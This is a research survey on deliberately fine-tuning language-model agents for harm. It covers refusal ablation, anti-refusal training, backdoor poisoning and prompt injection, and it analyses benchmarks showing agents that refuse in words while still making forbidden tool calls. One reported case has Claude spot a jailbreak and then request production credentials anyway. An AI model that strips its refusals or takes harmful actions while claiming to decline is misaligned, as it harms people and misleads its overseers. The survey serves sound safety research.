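# Deliberate fine-tuning to build malicious tool-using and computer-use agents

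## What it means to fine-tune a malicious agent

Malicious fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model to make it comply with harmful requests, to make it better at harmful work, or both. The models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to produce text of their own. Most developers also train their models to decline some requests, so a commercial chatbot will usually refuse to help with a fraud. Everything a model has learned, including when to refuse, is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anyone who can change the weights can therefore change which requests the model refuses.

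When models could only produce text, a person had to send the phishing email that a compliant model had written. Developers have since connected models to browsers, command lines and email accounts, so a model can send the email, read the reply and write again. Researchers call such a system an agent. It is still partly unclear whether deliberately training an agent toward harm weakens its caution about taking harmful actions sooner than its caution about producing harmful text, and how much competence the agent keeps once it stops refusing. The answers matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because a developer cannot recall them after release.

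### How a language model comes to act

To turn a language model into an agent, a developer wraps it in a harness, software that supplies a set of tools and runs them when the model's output calls for it. Suppose a user makes a harmless request to move a four o'clock run to tomorrow if it is going to rain in Boston this afternoon. The harness passes this request to the model with descriptions of two tools, one for looking up the weather and one for editing a calendar. The model has no current weather data, so it outputs a tool call, a short structured instruction that names the weather tool and the city. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result (rain from three o'clock) to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The model then outputs a call to the calendar tool. The harness moves the appointment and returns a confirmation, and the model tells the user that the run is now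 tomorrow.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes tool use as a contract in which the model "never runs anything on its own". Some tools run on the customer's machine and others, such as web search, on Anthropic's servers, but in both cases the model only emits a request and other software, the harness, acts on it. The harness can in principle block a harmful action, but it offers no such protection when the person who wants the harm also wrote the harness.

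A computer-use agent operates a browser or desktop as a person would. It runs the same loop with different tools, receiving the state of the screen and making calls that are clicks and keystrokes. A task may take dozens of rounds, and in each one the model might refuse to continue or simply make a mistake. The possibility of mistakes matters a good deal when measuring how dangerous an agent is.

### Training by example and training by reward

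A model's skill with tools comes largely from training. Anthropic advises developers to use its own formats for common tools because Claude has trained on thousands of successful runs with them and calls them more reliably. Fine-tuning lets other people train models to use tools on a smaller scale, and there are two main ways to do it.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects requests paired with the responses the model should have given, and training adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. Each example in the sample data in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* pairs a question about a city's weather with the correct tool call, so the model learns to produce an action rather than prose. OpenAI reports seeing improvements from only 50 to 100 examples.

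Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model without example answers. The model attempts each task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This suits agents because it is often easier to check whether a job got done than to write out every step. The method also has a limit that matters for misuse. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve this way, because there are no good attempts to reinforce. If that holds generally, reinforcement fine-tuning can strengthen an ability that a model already shows occasionally, but it is a poor way to create a new one.

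### Holding the weights, or training through a service

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of access an attacker might have. An attacker can add bad examples to someone else's training data, publish a malicious add-on for others to install, hold the model's weights, or upload data to a provider's fine-tuning service. Poisoned data and malicious add-ons corrupt another person's model. Someone who wants a malicious agent for their own use needs either the weights or the service.

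A provider keeps more control over a model fine-tuned through its own service than over one whose weights can be downloaded. A person who has downloaded the weights can train them on any data, edit them directly and run the result on private hardware, where nobody else sees the requests. A customer of a training service usually can do none of this. OpenAI, for example, screens training files automatically before using them, and customers then call the finished model through its interface. Because OpenAI still runs the model, it can in principle monitor its use or switch it off. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027.

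On Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, another fine-tuning service, the customer writes the data, the training environment and the measure of success, and the company runs the computation on its own machines. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) used Tinker to remove a model's refusals by rewarding harmful answers. Customers can also download the weights they have trained, after which the provider has no more control over them than if it had published them. The company's first model, Inkling, has public weights and can be fine-tuned on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

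### Removing refusals and adding skill

A malicious trainer may want to unlock abilities a model already has or to extend them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study in which OpenAI took the role of a well-funded attacker against its own model, calls the first anti-refusal training and the second domain-specific capability training. Because much of the relevant skill is dual-use, capability training may use legitimate material such as general science or defensive security exercises.

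Confusing removing a model's refusals with teaching it new skills leads to bad predictions. Removing refusals adds nothing on tasks the original model never refused, such as the cybersecurity tests that Wallace and colleagues used. But an expert model that declines every harmful request may need no new skills to become dangerous once its refusals are removed.

Refusals can also be removed without training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activity of chat models as they processed harmful and harmless instructions. From the average difference, they found a single pattern, or "direction", associated with refusing. Suppressing it made the models largely stop refusing harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground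 that yoga could be dangerous. The result held across 13 open models. They then permanently edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce the pattern. This method is called refusal ablation, and users often call the resulting models "abliterated". It requires access to the weights but no examples of harmful responses, and it serves only the anti-refusal aim because it teaches the model nothing new.

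Later work found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies families of directions, spanning up to five dimensions, that control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven sets of requests that a model might refuse because they are harmful, incomplete or beyond its abilities, and found distinct directions for different kinds of request. Removing the safety-related direction made refusals on safety grounds collapse, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. An ablated agent may therefore still stop and ask for missing information, which an observer could mistake for leftover caution. All three studies used prompts and written replies, so they don't show whether the same edit also removes whatever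 restrains a model in the middle of a task.

### Neighbouring problems

Several other failures produce an agent that does harm, and reports of them often get mixed up with deliberate fine-tuning.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its refusals without changing its weights, so the model is just as cautious with the next user. For that reason, Li and colleagues exclude jailbreaks from their survey, along with attacks that work through retrieved content. The latter include prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read while working. The victim of prompt injection is the agent's user, whereas the person who fine-tunes a malicious agent normally uses it or sells it to someone who will.

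Fine-tuning can also produce agents that harm their own users. In some of the experiments that Li and colleagues review, poisoned training data gave agents a backdoor, which made them misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared, perhaps in an invisible part of a web page. In one case the poisoning also improved the agent's performance on its ordinary tasks, so an unsuspecting developer would think the training had succeeded.

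Fine-tuning can also make an agent more harmful by accident. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing and coding. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, became 20 percentage points better at ordinary web tasks, but its completion rate on harmful web tasks also rose by 38 points and its refusal rate on them fell by 24. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a related effect in a larger Llama model. Fine-tuning on records of benign tool use raised the rate at which it leaked information or resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios, to 15.5% in one version, though the effect appeared only in narrow settings. If a published agent refuses less than its parent model, its developer may therefore have intended that or may never have checked.

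### Three measures, and why they come apart

Most of the evidence on these questions uses one of three measures. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. An agent's attack success rate is the share of harmful tasks that it carries out. Benign task success is the share of harmless tasks that it completes, a measure of general competence. Studies of chat use "attack success rate" more loosely. Arditi and colleagues used it for the share of written replies that a classifier judged to have got past refusal, with no action involved.

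It is tempting to treat refusal and attack success as opposites, but a harmful task can end in a third way. The agent accepts it and then fails. If every task ends in exactly one of the three ways, then

attack success rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share completed of the tasks not refused.

An agent that accepts every harmful request but completes none has a refusal rate of 0%, the worst possible, and an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible. The web-browsing results of Hahm and colleagues include agents that come close to this. Each cell below gives the figure before and after training on harmless demonstrations, and the fourth column is calculated from the second and third using the formula.

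| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful tasks completed | Completed, of those not refused | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% → 8% | 24% → 62% | 35% → 67% | 2% → 22% |
| GLM-4-9B | 3% → 5% | 27% → 54% | 28% → 57% | 5% → 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% → 13% | 14% → 57% | 15% → 65% | 3% → 7% |

Before training, Qwen refused almost nothing and still did little harm, because it accepted more than four fifths of the harmful tasks and then failed at them. After training, it refused more often but completed four times as many harmful tasks, so the refusal rate alone would make the model look safer. The percentages fit a set of 63 harmful tasks, in which case refusals would have risen only from two to eight, an increase that means little. Llama is the only one of the three models whose refusals really fell.

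The same thing happened with GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model. After Hahm and colleagues trained it on coding tasks, it completed 42% of harmful tasks, up from 30%, while its refusal rate fell only from 40% to 37%. By subtraction, about 9 of the 12 additional percentage points came from tasks it had previously accepted and failed, so most of the increase in harm came from greater skill.

An agent can also refuse in words and still carry out a harmful task. In another experiment, Hahm and colleagues forced every response of their fine-tuned Llama agents to begin with "I can't". The web agent then refused all the harmful tasks and carried out none, but the coding agent still carried out 48%. The forced opening also cut success on benign web tasks from 22% to 10%. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, so neither the refusal rate nor the harmful-task completion rate means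 much unless benign task success is reported too. The absolute figures are rough. Without the forced opening, the web agent completed 76% of harmful tasks in this experiment, against 62% in the table.

Testers often measure benign task success on different tasks from the harmful ones, which makes the two success rates hard to compare. Untrained Qwen completed 14% of the harmful web tasks and 3% of the benign ones, probably because the harmful tasks were easier. To find out whether an agent holds back because a task is harmful, a tester needs a harmful and a harmless version of the same task.

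## Chat refusals compared with tool calls in unmodified models

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks for agents, each paired with a harmless counterpart. In one task the agent must find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order, while in the counterpart it must find the right consular office and report a lost passport. The tasks cover 11 categories of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each needs between two and eight tools, usually in a particular order because later steps depend on earlier results. Every task comes in four versions, with detailed or open-ended instructions and with or without a hint about which tool to call first, which makes 440 in all. The tools are stand-ins that return prepared results.

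Most of the score comes from a human-written checklist for each task, with items such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and whether it sent the email to the right address. A language model grades only narrow points, such as whether a phishing email is plausible. An agent that meets some of the criteria gets partial credit, and the harm score is the average over all tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored task completion because earlier work had found that some jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more compliant.

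Scores on the benign tasks help show whether an agent fails because it refuses or because it can't do the task. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks and scored 90.1% on the rest, against 89.9% on the benign set, so refusal accounted for nearly all the harm it failed to do. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B refused about nine in ten harmful tasks and scored only 33% on the rest, but it also scored only 39% on the benign set. The Llama models often formatted tool calls incorrectly, which made them look safer than their refusals alone would.

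In a side experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote the tasks as chat requests that needed no tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these but only 50.0% of the agent versions. Three Claude models also refused more in chat, by about seven points each. The paper reports using 76 tasks, but its percentages are all fractions of 44, so seven points would be three tasks. Only the GPT-4o gap is large enough to mean much by itself. All four models date from 2024.

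### The same requests put to newer models

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, ran the public AgentHarm tasks on eight open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They tested the same requests in three conditions. In the first, the model was in a chat without tools. In the second, it could see the tools but was told to reply in prose. In the third, it had the tools and was told to act. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused.

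| Model | Chat | Tools visible, reply in prose | Tools and instruction to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

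All eight models refused less often with tools than in chat. Seven of them had nearly the same refusal rate in chat, but their rates as agents ranged from 10% to 79%, so a chat test would have been little help in choosing the most cautious agent. Much of the drop came from merely showing the model the tools. A system prompt that described the model as an agent, without any tools, made no consistent difference. Refusal was measured differently in the two settings, since a language model judged the chat replies while the tool runs were scored by whether the model called the relevant function.

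The harness affects refusals at least as much as the model does. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of AgentHarm tasks in the original tests, but 10% when Rodríguez and colleagues told it to act. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that it refused 58% of a different set of requests in chat and 3% as an agent. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no harmful tasks until the harness gave them a safety-reasoning step and an explicit option to refuse, after which both refused more than 90%. An agent's refusal rate therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, which anyone who runs their own agent can choose.

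The closest matched comparison for the big commercial models found a smaller gap. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful requests that each came with an image, with and without tools for zooming in, reading text, tagging objects and running code on the picture. With the tools, the share of requests that the models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, including from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Replacing the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image left the rate almost unchanged, so what the tool returned was probably not the cause. These tools only inspect a picture, and the judge scored the final written answer, so the results are little evidence of how the same models would behave with tools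 that can do damage.

Running a model inside a research framework can have a much larger effect. In *SciHazard* (2026), a test of dangerous scientific requests, DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate fell from 53.7% to 12.1% when it ran inside one.

### Refusing in words while making the call

Comparing a chat run with a tool run misses cases in which the model refuses in its text but still acts in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested for this in six frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. They gave each model mock business tools in six fields, such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law, and asked for things that the rules of the field forbid. Most of the requests used known jailbreak techniques. For each of 17,420 runs, which included legitimate requests as a control, they recorded separately whether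 the model attempted a forbidden call and whether its final message refused.

GPT-5.2 was the most extreme case. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, it refused in words in 266 runs but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% for Claude. A system prompt that stressed safety lowered the rates to between 1% (Claude) and 31% (DeepSeek), which still left 219 such runs across the six models. The final message comes after all the calls, so in some of these runs the model may have fetched a record, seen what it was and declined to pass it on. In a real system, the query would still have gone through.

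Under a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. However, Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude's advantage to avoiding tools rather than to better judgement. But avoiding tools does not prove a lack of judgement, because a careful model would also make no call in response to a forbidden request.

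In another test, software that blocked forbidden calls cut the amount of private data that reached the final answers. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the protection came entirely from the software.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same split between refusals and tool calls in seven small open-weight models, without jailbreaks. Each of their 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant web page, and the models' only tool fetched that page. The models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their harmful calls. This share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 47% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. On average, harmful answers followed 74.5% of calls.

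Models could also give harmful answers without calling the tool. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests but answered 67.2% of them harmfully, mostly using information learned in training. Counting only calls would have made it look like the safest of the seven models.

Nawal and colleagues then tested whether training a model to refuse in writing also stops it from making harmful tool calls. They fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with ordinary answers, with no tool calls in the training data. Harmful calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. All three models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of benign requests.

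The same recipe failed in the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its benign calls fell to 81%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool on benign requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced strings of repeated tool-call markers. This was a pilot with one training run per model, so the recipe might have succeeded in different models on another run. Still, the three successes suggest that refusing in chat and holding back from harmful tool calls are partly connected. If so, training that removes one may also weaken the other.

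### Conditioned divergence

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over to a tool call. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three. Each set put one request to the model in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. Half of the sets were harmful, which gives 384 harmful sets per model. A fixed list of 20 rules decided whether a call was unsafe, for example because it left a required approval blank. Their main measure is

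conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) ÷ (all requests refused in chat).

Suppose a model refuses eight of ten harmful requests in chat and answers the other two. With tools, it makes unsafe calls on both of the requests it answered and on two that it refused. Conditioned divergence measures how often a chat refusal fails to carry over to tool calls, so it counts only the eight refused requests and equals 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. The overall rate of unsafe calls is 40%.

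The table gives the results for ordinary tool use, without the added pressure. The last column comes from an experiment on the models' internal activity, described below.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 20% |
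| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 34% |

Between 10% and 52% of refused requests led to unsafe tool calls, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Jailbreak-style pressure clearly raised the rate only in Qwen and Mistral. A system prompt with explicit safety rules lowered it in every model. Gemma's rate fell from 25% under a neutral prompt to 3%, but Qwen's was still 39%.

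Tools did not make every model more harmful overall. Mistral complied with 56% of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 35% of them. Gemma and Command R also made unsafe calls on fewer requests than they had complied with in chat. Only Qwen showed a large rise, from 25% to 54%, and Llama showed a small one. Command R's divergence was low because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe.

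The measure is also a weak basis for ranking models because each model is scored only on the requests it refused. A model that refuses only the most blatant requests is therefore tested on different prompts from one that refuses nearly everything. The tool versions of the prompts also named particular tools, so wording may account for some of the gap.

### Why refusal weakens when tools are present

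Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause in the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that Arditi and colleagues had linked to refusing. They measured its strength at the last point before the model starts its output and found it weaker with tools than in chat in all five models except Llama.

The strength of the signal also predicted whether a run would be safe. In the five models, a randomly chosen unsafe run had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model (an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86). Chance would be 50%.

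To test whether the signal controlled the unsafe calls or only predicted them, the researchers replaced its strength in each harmful request with tools with its value from the matching chat prompt, then let the model continue. If the weak signal were the only cause, the unsafe calls should have stopped. The intervention prevented only 13% to 34% of them in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. Most of the prevented calls disappeared because the model called no tool at all. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

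Strengthening the signal further had the same drawback. In Mistral and Llama, the setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of benign ones. The direction seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts. It may also measure refusal poorly in some of these models. Deleting it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more in chat, the opposite of what Arditi and colleagues found, and only Command R's direction passed the quality check from their original method.

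Rodríguez and colleagues offer a somewhat different account. Their eight models still represented whether a request was harmful when tools were present. A direction learned from chat still separated harmful from harmless requests, with scores of 0.76 to 0.91 on the same scale. But the models needed a stronger harm signal before they refused, so many requests that were above the refusal threshold in chat fell below it with tools.

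Refusal with tools was also easier to break than refusal in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused in both settings and suppressed its refusal directions by increasing amounts. Refusal with tools failed with less suppression, although they call this result only suggestive. The results were clearer when they used an automated search for extra text that defeats refusal. Within 40 steps, the search broke all of Llama-3.1-70B's refusals with tools and none of its refusals in chat. If the same holds for fine-tuning, a small amount might remove refusals with tools while leaving most chat refusals in place.

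Pan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the format of tool descriptions. Harnesses normally list tools in a machine-readable layout. Llama-3.1-8B's score for telling harmful from harmless requests was 0.93 in chat, but adding these lists to its input cut the score to 0.74. Rewriting the same descriptions as plain text raised it to 0.89. Keeping the layout but replacing the words with nonsense left it at 0.78. The researchers suggest that training on tool use may have taught models to treat the layout itself as a cue to act.

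### Workplace rules and crime

Cartagena and Teixeira, like Gupta and colleagues, mostly counted breaches of workplace rules, such as opening patient records or sending a document to an unapproved address. These breaches are serious for a hospital or bank that wants to use agents, and they are a fair test of whether a model's caution in chat carries over to its tool calls. But an employee with the same access could commit most of them in a few clicks. The agents did not have to choose a victim, keep up a deception for weeks, get past a security system or hide the proceeds. The tools in *Mind the GAP* returned everything without requiring a login, and Gupta and colleagues scored tool calls without running them.

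The right response is also less clear than with a request for a forged passport, because the user of a company system may be entitled to the record, and a blank approval field may be due to carelessness. The forbidden-action rules in *Mind the GAP* flagged 3.8% of the legitimate control runs, and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. A conditioned divergence of 52% does not mean a 52% chance of a successful fraud. AgentHarm's tasks are closer to crime, but Andriushchenko and colleagues made them fairly easy and describe them as proxies for harm.

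### Computer-use agents

Agents that work on a whole computer have more ways to do damage, and the harm can be harder to spot. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,653 tasks that look like ordinary jobs such as debugging or maintenance. Each step is plausible, but completing the job steals data, destroys files or does some other harm. They ran the tasks in three agent frameworks: Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the open-source OpenClaw, and IFlow. A language model then judged the full record of what the agent did in each run.

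The framework often mattered more than the model. Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, carried out 24.6% of the harmful tasks in Claude Code, 71.1% in OpenClaw and 90.0% in IFlow. GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, carried out 71% to 89% in all three. The 73.63% highlighted in the abstract is well below the highest rate.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in IFlow had done something harmful in 23% of tasks after the first step and in 68% after the third. The best of the classifiers meant to detect dangerous requests flagged only 27% of the tasks, even when given every step written out.

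*AgentHazard* has no chat version of its tasks and no harmless versions for comparison. Its high rates could come from agents that would have refused if they had noticed the harm, and its low rates from agents that could not do the tasks. Feng and colleagues also screened candidate tasks by running them with one model, Qwen3-Coder, and this screening may have favoured tasks that agents can finish.

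*SEAM* (2026) pairs harmful tasks with harmless versions and covers tasks whose harm appears only on the screen. Apart from one weaker model, the open-weight and flagship models completed 92% to nearly 100% of the harmless versions, so they were able to do the work. They carried out the harm in 71% to 92% of cases when they acted without reasoning first, and in 18% to 52% when they reasoned first. The proprietary models carried out the harm far less often, but three of the five also completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions.

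Rodríguez and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could, so the gaps they found may be smaller in models that reason before each call. Reasoning does not always help, however. In one run of *Mind the GAP*, Claude correctly identified a jailbreak attempt in its reasoning and resolved not to go along with it. It then decided to "let the access controls handle" the question of permission and requested four sets of production credentials.

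## Whether training erodes caution in action faster than refusal in chat

Unmodified models already refuse less when they have tools, so a fine-tuned model's lower refusal rate with tools doesn't by itself show that training eroded caution faster there. In tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of harmful requests in chat and 10% with tools. If fine-tuning reduced these rates to 70% and zero, someone who saw only the final rates could wrongly conclude that training had destroyed the agent's caution and only slightly weakened the chatbot's, even though the agent rarely refused before training.

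The idea that agents lose caution faster therefore contains two claims. The first is that models refuse less often with tools than in chat before any fine-tuning, and evidence from unmodified models supports this fairly well. The second is that the same training reduces refusal faster with tools. Testing this requires measuring chat and tool refusals on the same requests at several points in the same training run, and no published study appears to have done so. Most research on how training erodes safety concerns chat. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, knew of only a few papers on the same problem in agents.

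If a model's refusal rate with tools only starts lower than its rate in chat, a developer can measure the gap before release and expect the two rates to decline roughly together under fine-tuning. If it also falls faster, a light fine-tune could produce a model that carries out almost any harmful task with tools but still passes screening done only through chat.

### The answer depends on the scale

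Whether refusal erodes faster in chat or with tools can depend on how erosion is measured. In a hypothetical example, fine-tuning lowers a model's refusal rate from 95% to 60% in chat and from 40% to 10% with tools. Refusal falls by more percentage points in chat (35 against 30), but the model keeps 63% of its original refusals in chat and only 25% with tools. Compliance with harmful requests rises eightfold in chat, from 5% to 40%, and only by half with tools, from 60% to 90%, so by that measure erosion is again faster in chat.

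The change in percentage points shows how many more harmful requests in every hundred get through, and the share kept shows how much of the original safeguard remains. Neither is a good way to tell whether training acts more strongly in one setting than the other, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move in one direction. The odds of refusal, meaning refusals divided by non-refusals (19 to 1 for a 95% refusal rate), handle this better.

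Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that a model refuses when an internal harm signal is strong enough, and that the signal must be stronger when the model is using tools. If training weakened the signal equally in chat and tool use, it would cut the odds of refusal by roughly the same factor in each. The table, also invented, shows what an observer would then see.

| Odds of refusal divided by | Refused in chat | Refused with tools | Points lost in chat | Points lost with tools |
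|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 95% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 25% | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 70% | 8% | 25 | 32 |
| 100 | 16% | 1% | 79 | 39 |

By construction, training has an equally strong effect in both settings in every row. Even so, the agent loses three times as many points as the chatbot early on, while the chatbot loses twice as many as the agent by the end. Testing the model only once after training could therefore give either result, depending on when training stopped. In the earlier example, the odds of refusal fell by a factor of about 13 in chat and 6 with tools, so refusal eroded faster in chat on this scale.

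The same problem shows up in real data on unmodified models. Takehi and colleagues found that adding tools raised the average share of harmful requests that models failed to refuse, from 40.7% to 47.7% for open-weight models and from 22.1% to 26.3% for proprietary ones. The increase was larger for open-weight models in percentage points (7.0 against 4.2) but slightly larger for proprietary models in relative terms (19% against 17%).

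### What happens during a training run

Fine-tuning can erode refusal in chat quickly or gradually. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites earlier experiments with Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo in which fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data sharply reduced refusal of adversarial prompts within five training steps. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), the safety of Qwen2.5-7B fell steadily with each pass through a training set that mixed harmful examples with school maths problems. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) extended some runs to 1,000 steps to test whether the loss of safety persisted. All of these measurements come from chat, so they don't show whether caution in action erodes faster.

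Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on the other half of the question in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. They trained Qwen and Llama models to answer difficult factual questions with a search tool, mainly by rewarding correct answers. Nothing in the training data was harmful. A language model then scored the responses to harmful requests from 0 to 100, once for how firmly the model refused and once for how harmless its search queries were.

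Training did not weaken verbal refusal. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 91.8 before training and 92.5 after, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 96.2 and 97.1. When asked how to launder money, the trained Qwen declined and searched for the consequences of money laundering instead. But when a trigger was added that made the models search before they could refuse, their queries grew more harmful across four checkpoints over 200 training steps, while their accuracy on ordinary questions improved.

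Yang and colleagues think the reward explains this. A query that closely mirrors the question tends to find the answer, so training favours mirroring even when the question is harmful. They also found an internal pattern in Qwen that controlled how harmful its queries were and was almost unrelated to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. Training could therefore change one without changing the other.

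This is what one would expect if caution in action eroded faster, but the study doesn't settle the matter. The published curves track the safety of searches through training but not refusal. The refusal scores cover whole responses, searches included, so they don't cleanly measure chat. The abstract reports that training cut search safety by up to 68.6% relative to the untrained models, but that number matches the effect of adding the trigger to the already trained Qwen, which lowered its score from 72.3 to 22.7. The untrained Qwen also did badly under the trigger, scoring about 36 in a related test, while trained versions scored between 22 and 46 depending on the trigger and the search tool. Much of the drop therefore came from the trigger. A second training algorithm, which produced the checkpoint curves, did more damage.

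One of the larger models, Qwen-2.5-14B, scored 94.5 for refusal after training but only 22.8 for the safety of its searches, even with no trigger. Without a search safety score from before training, we can't tell whether training caused this gap.

### Lost caution or gained skill

The closest controlled evidence on tool refusals comes from Hahm and colleagues, who tested the same agents before and after one pass of training on harmless demonstrations. On web tasks, the clearest loss of refusals was in Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 20 of the 63 harmful tasks before training and five after. The model also became better at both harmful and harmless tasks.

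Hahm and colleagues report no tests of the agents partway through training and no measurements of their refusals in chat, even in the appendices. In the closest check, GPT-4o read each web task, without carrying it out, and judged whether an agent should do it. It labelled all 70 harmful tasks unsafe and all 70 harmless ones safe, which confirms that the tasks are clear-cut, but GPT-4o was not one of the fine-tuned agents.

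The figures do allow a rough split between lost caution and gained skill. Since attack success depends on both how many harmful tasks an agent accepts and how many of those it completes, a rise in it has two parts:

- lost caution = rise in the share accepted × average completion rate of accepted tasks
- gained skill = rise in that completion rate × average share accepted

Each average is the mean of the values before and after training. For the Llama web agent, the share accepted rose by 24 points and the average completion rate was 51%, and multiplying the two attributes about 12 points to lost caution. The completion rate rose by 32 points and the average share accepted was 80%, which attributes 26 points to skill. The next table applies the same calculation to all eight agents that Hahm and colleagues tested. Its last three columns are in percentage points and may not add up exactly because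 of rounding.

| Agent | Harmful tasks refused | Rise in attack success | From lost caution | From gained skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 32% → 8% | 38 | 12 | 26 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 3% → 5% | 27 | −1 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 13% | 43 | −4 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 15% → 3% | 23 | 7 | 15 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 14% → 1% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 6% → 3% | 28 | 2 | 25 |
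| GPT-4o-mini, code | 40% → 37% | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, code | 20% → 3% | 28 | 12 | 16 |

Skill accounts for most of the rise in seven of the eight cases. The Qwen web agent is the most extreme case. For GPT-4o-mini, simple subtraction put skill's share slightly lower, at about 9 of the 12 points, because it counted every task the agent stopped refusing as completed.

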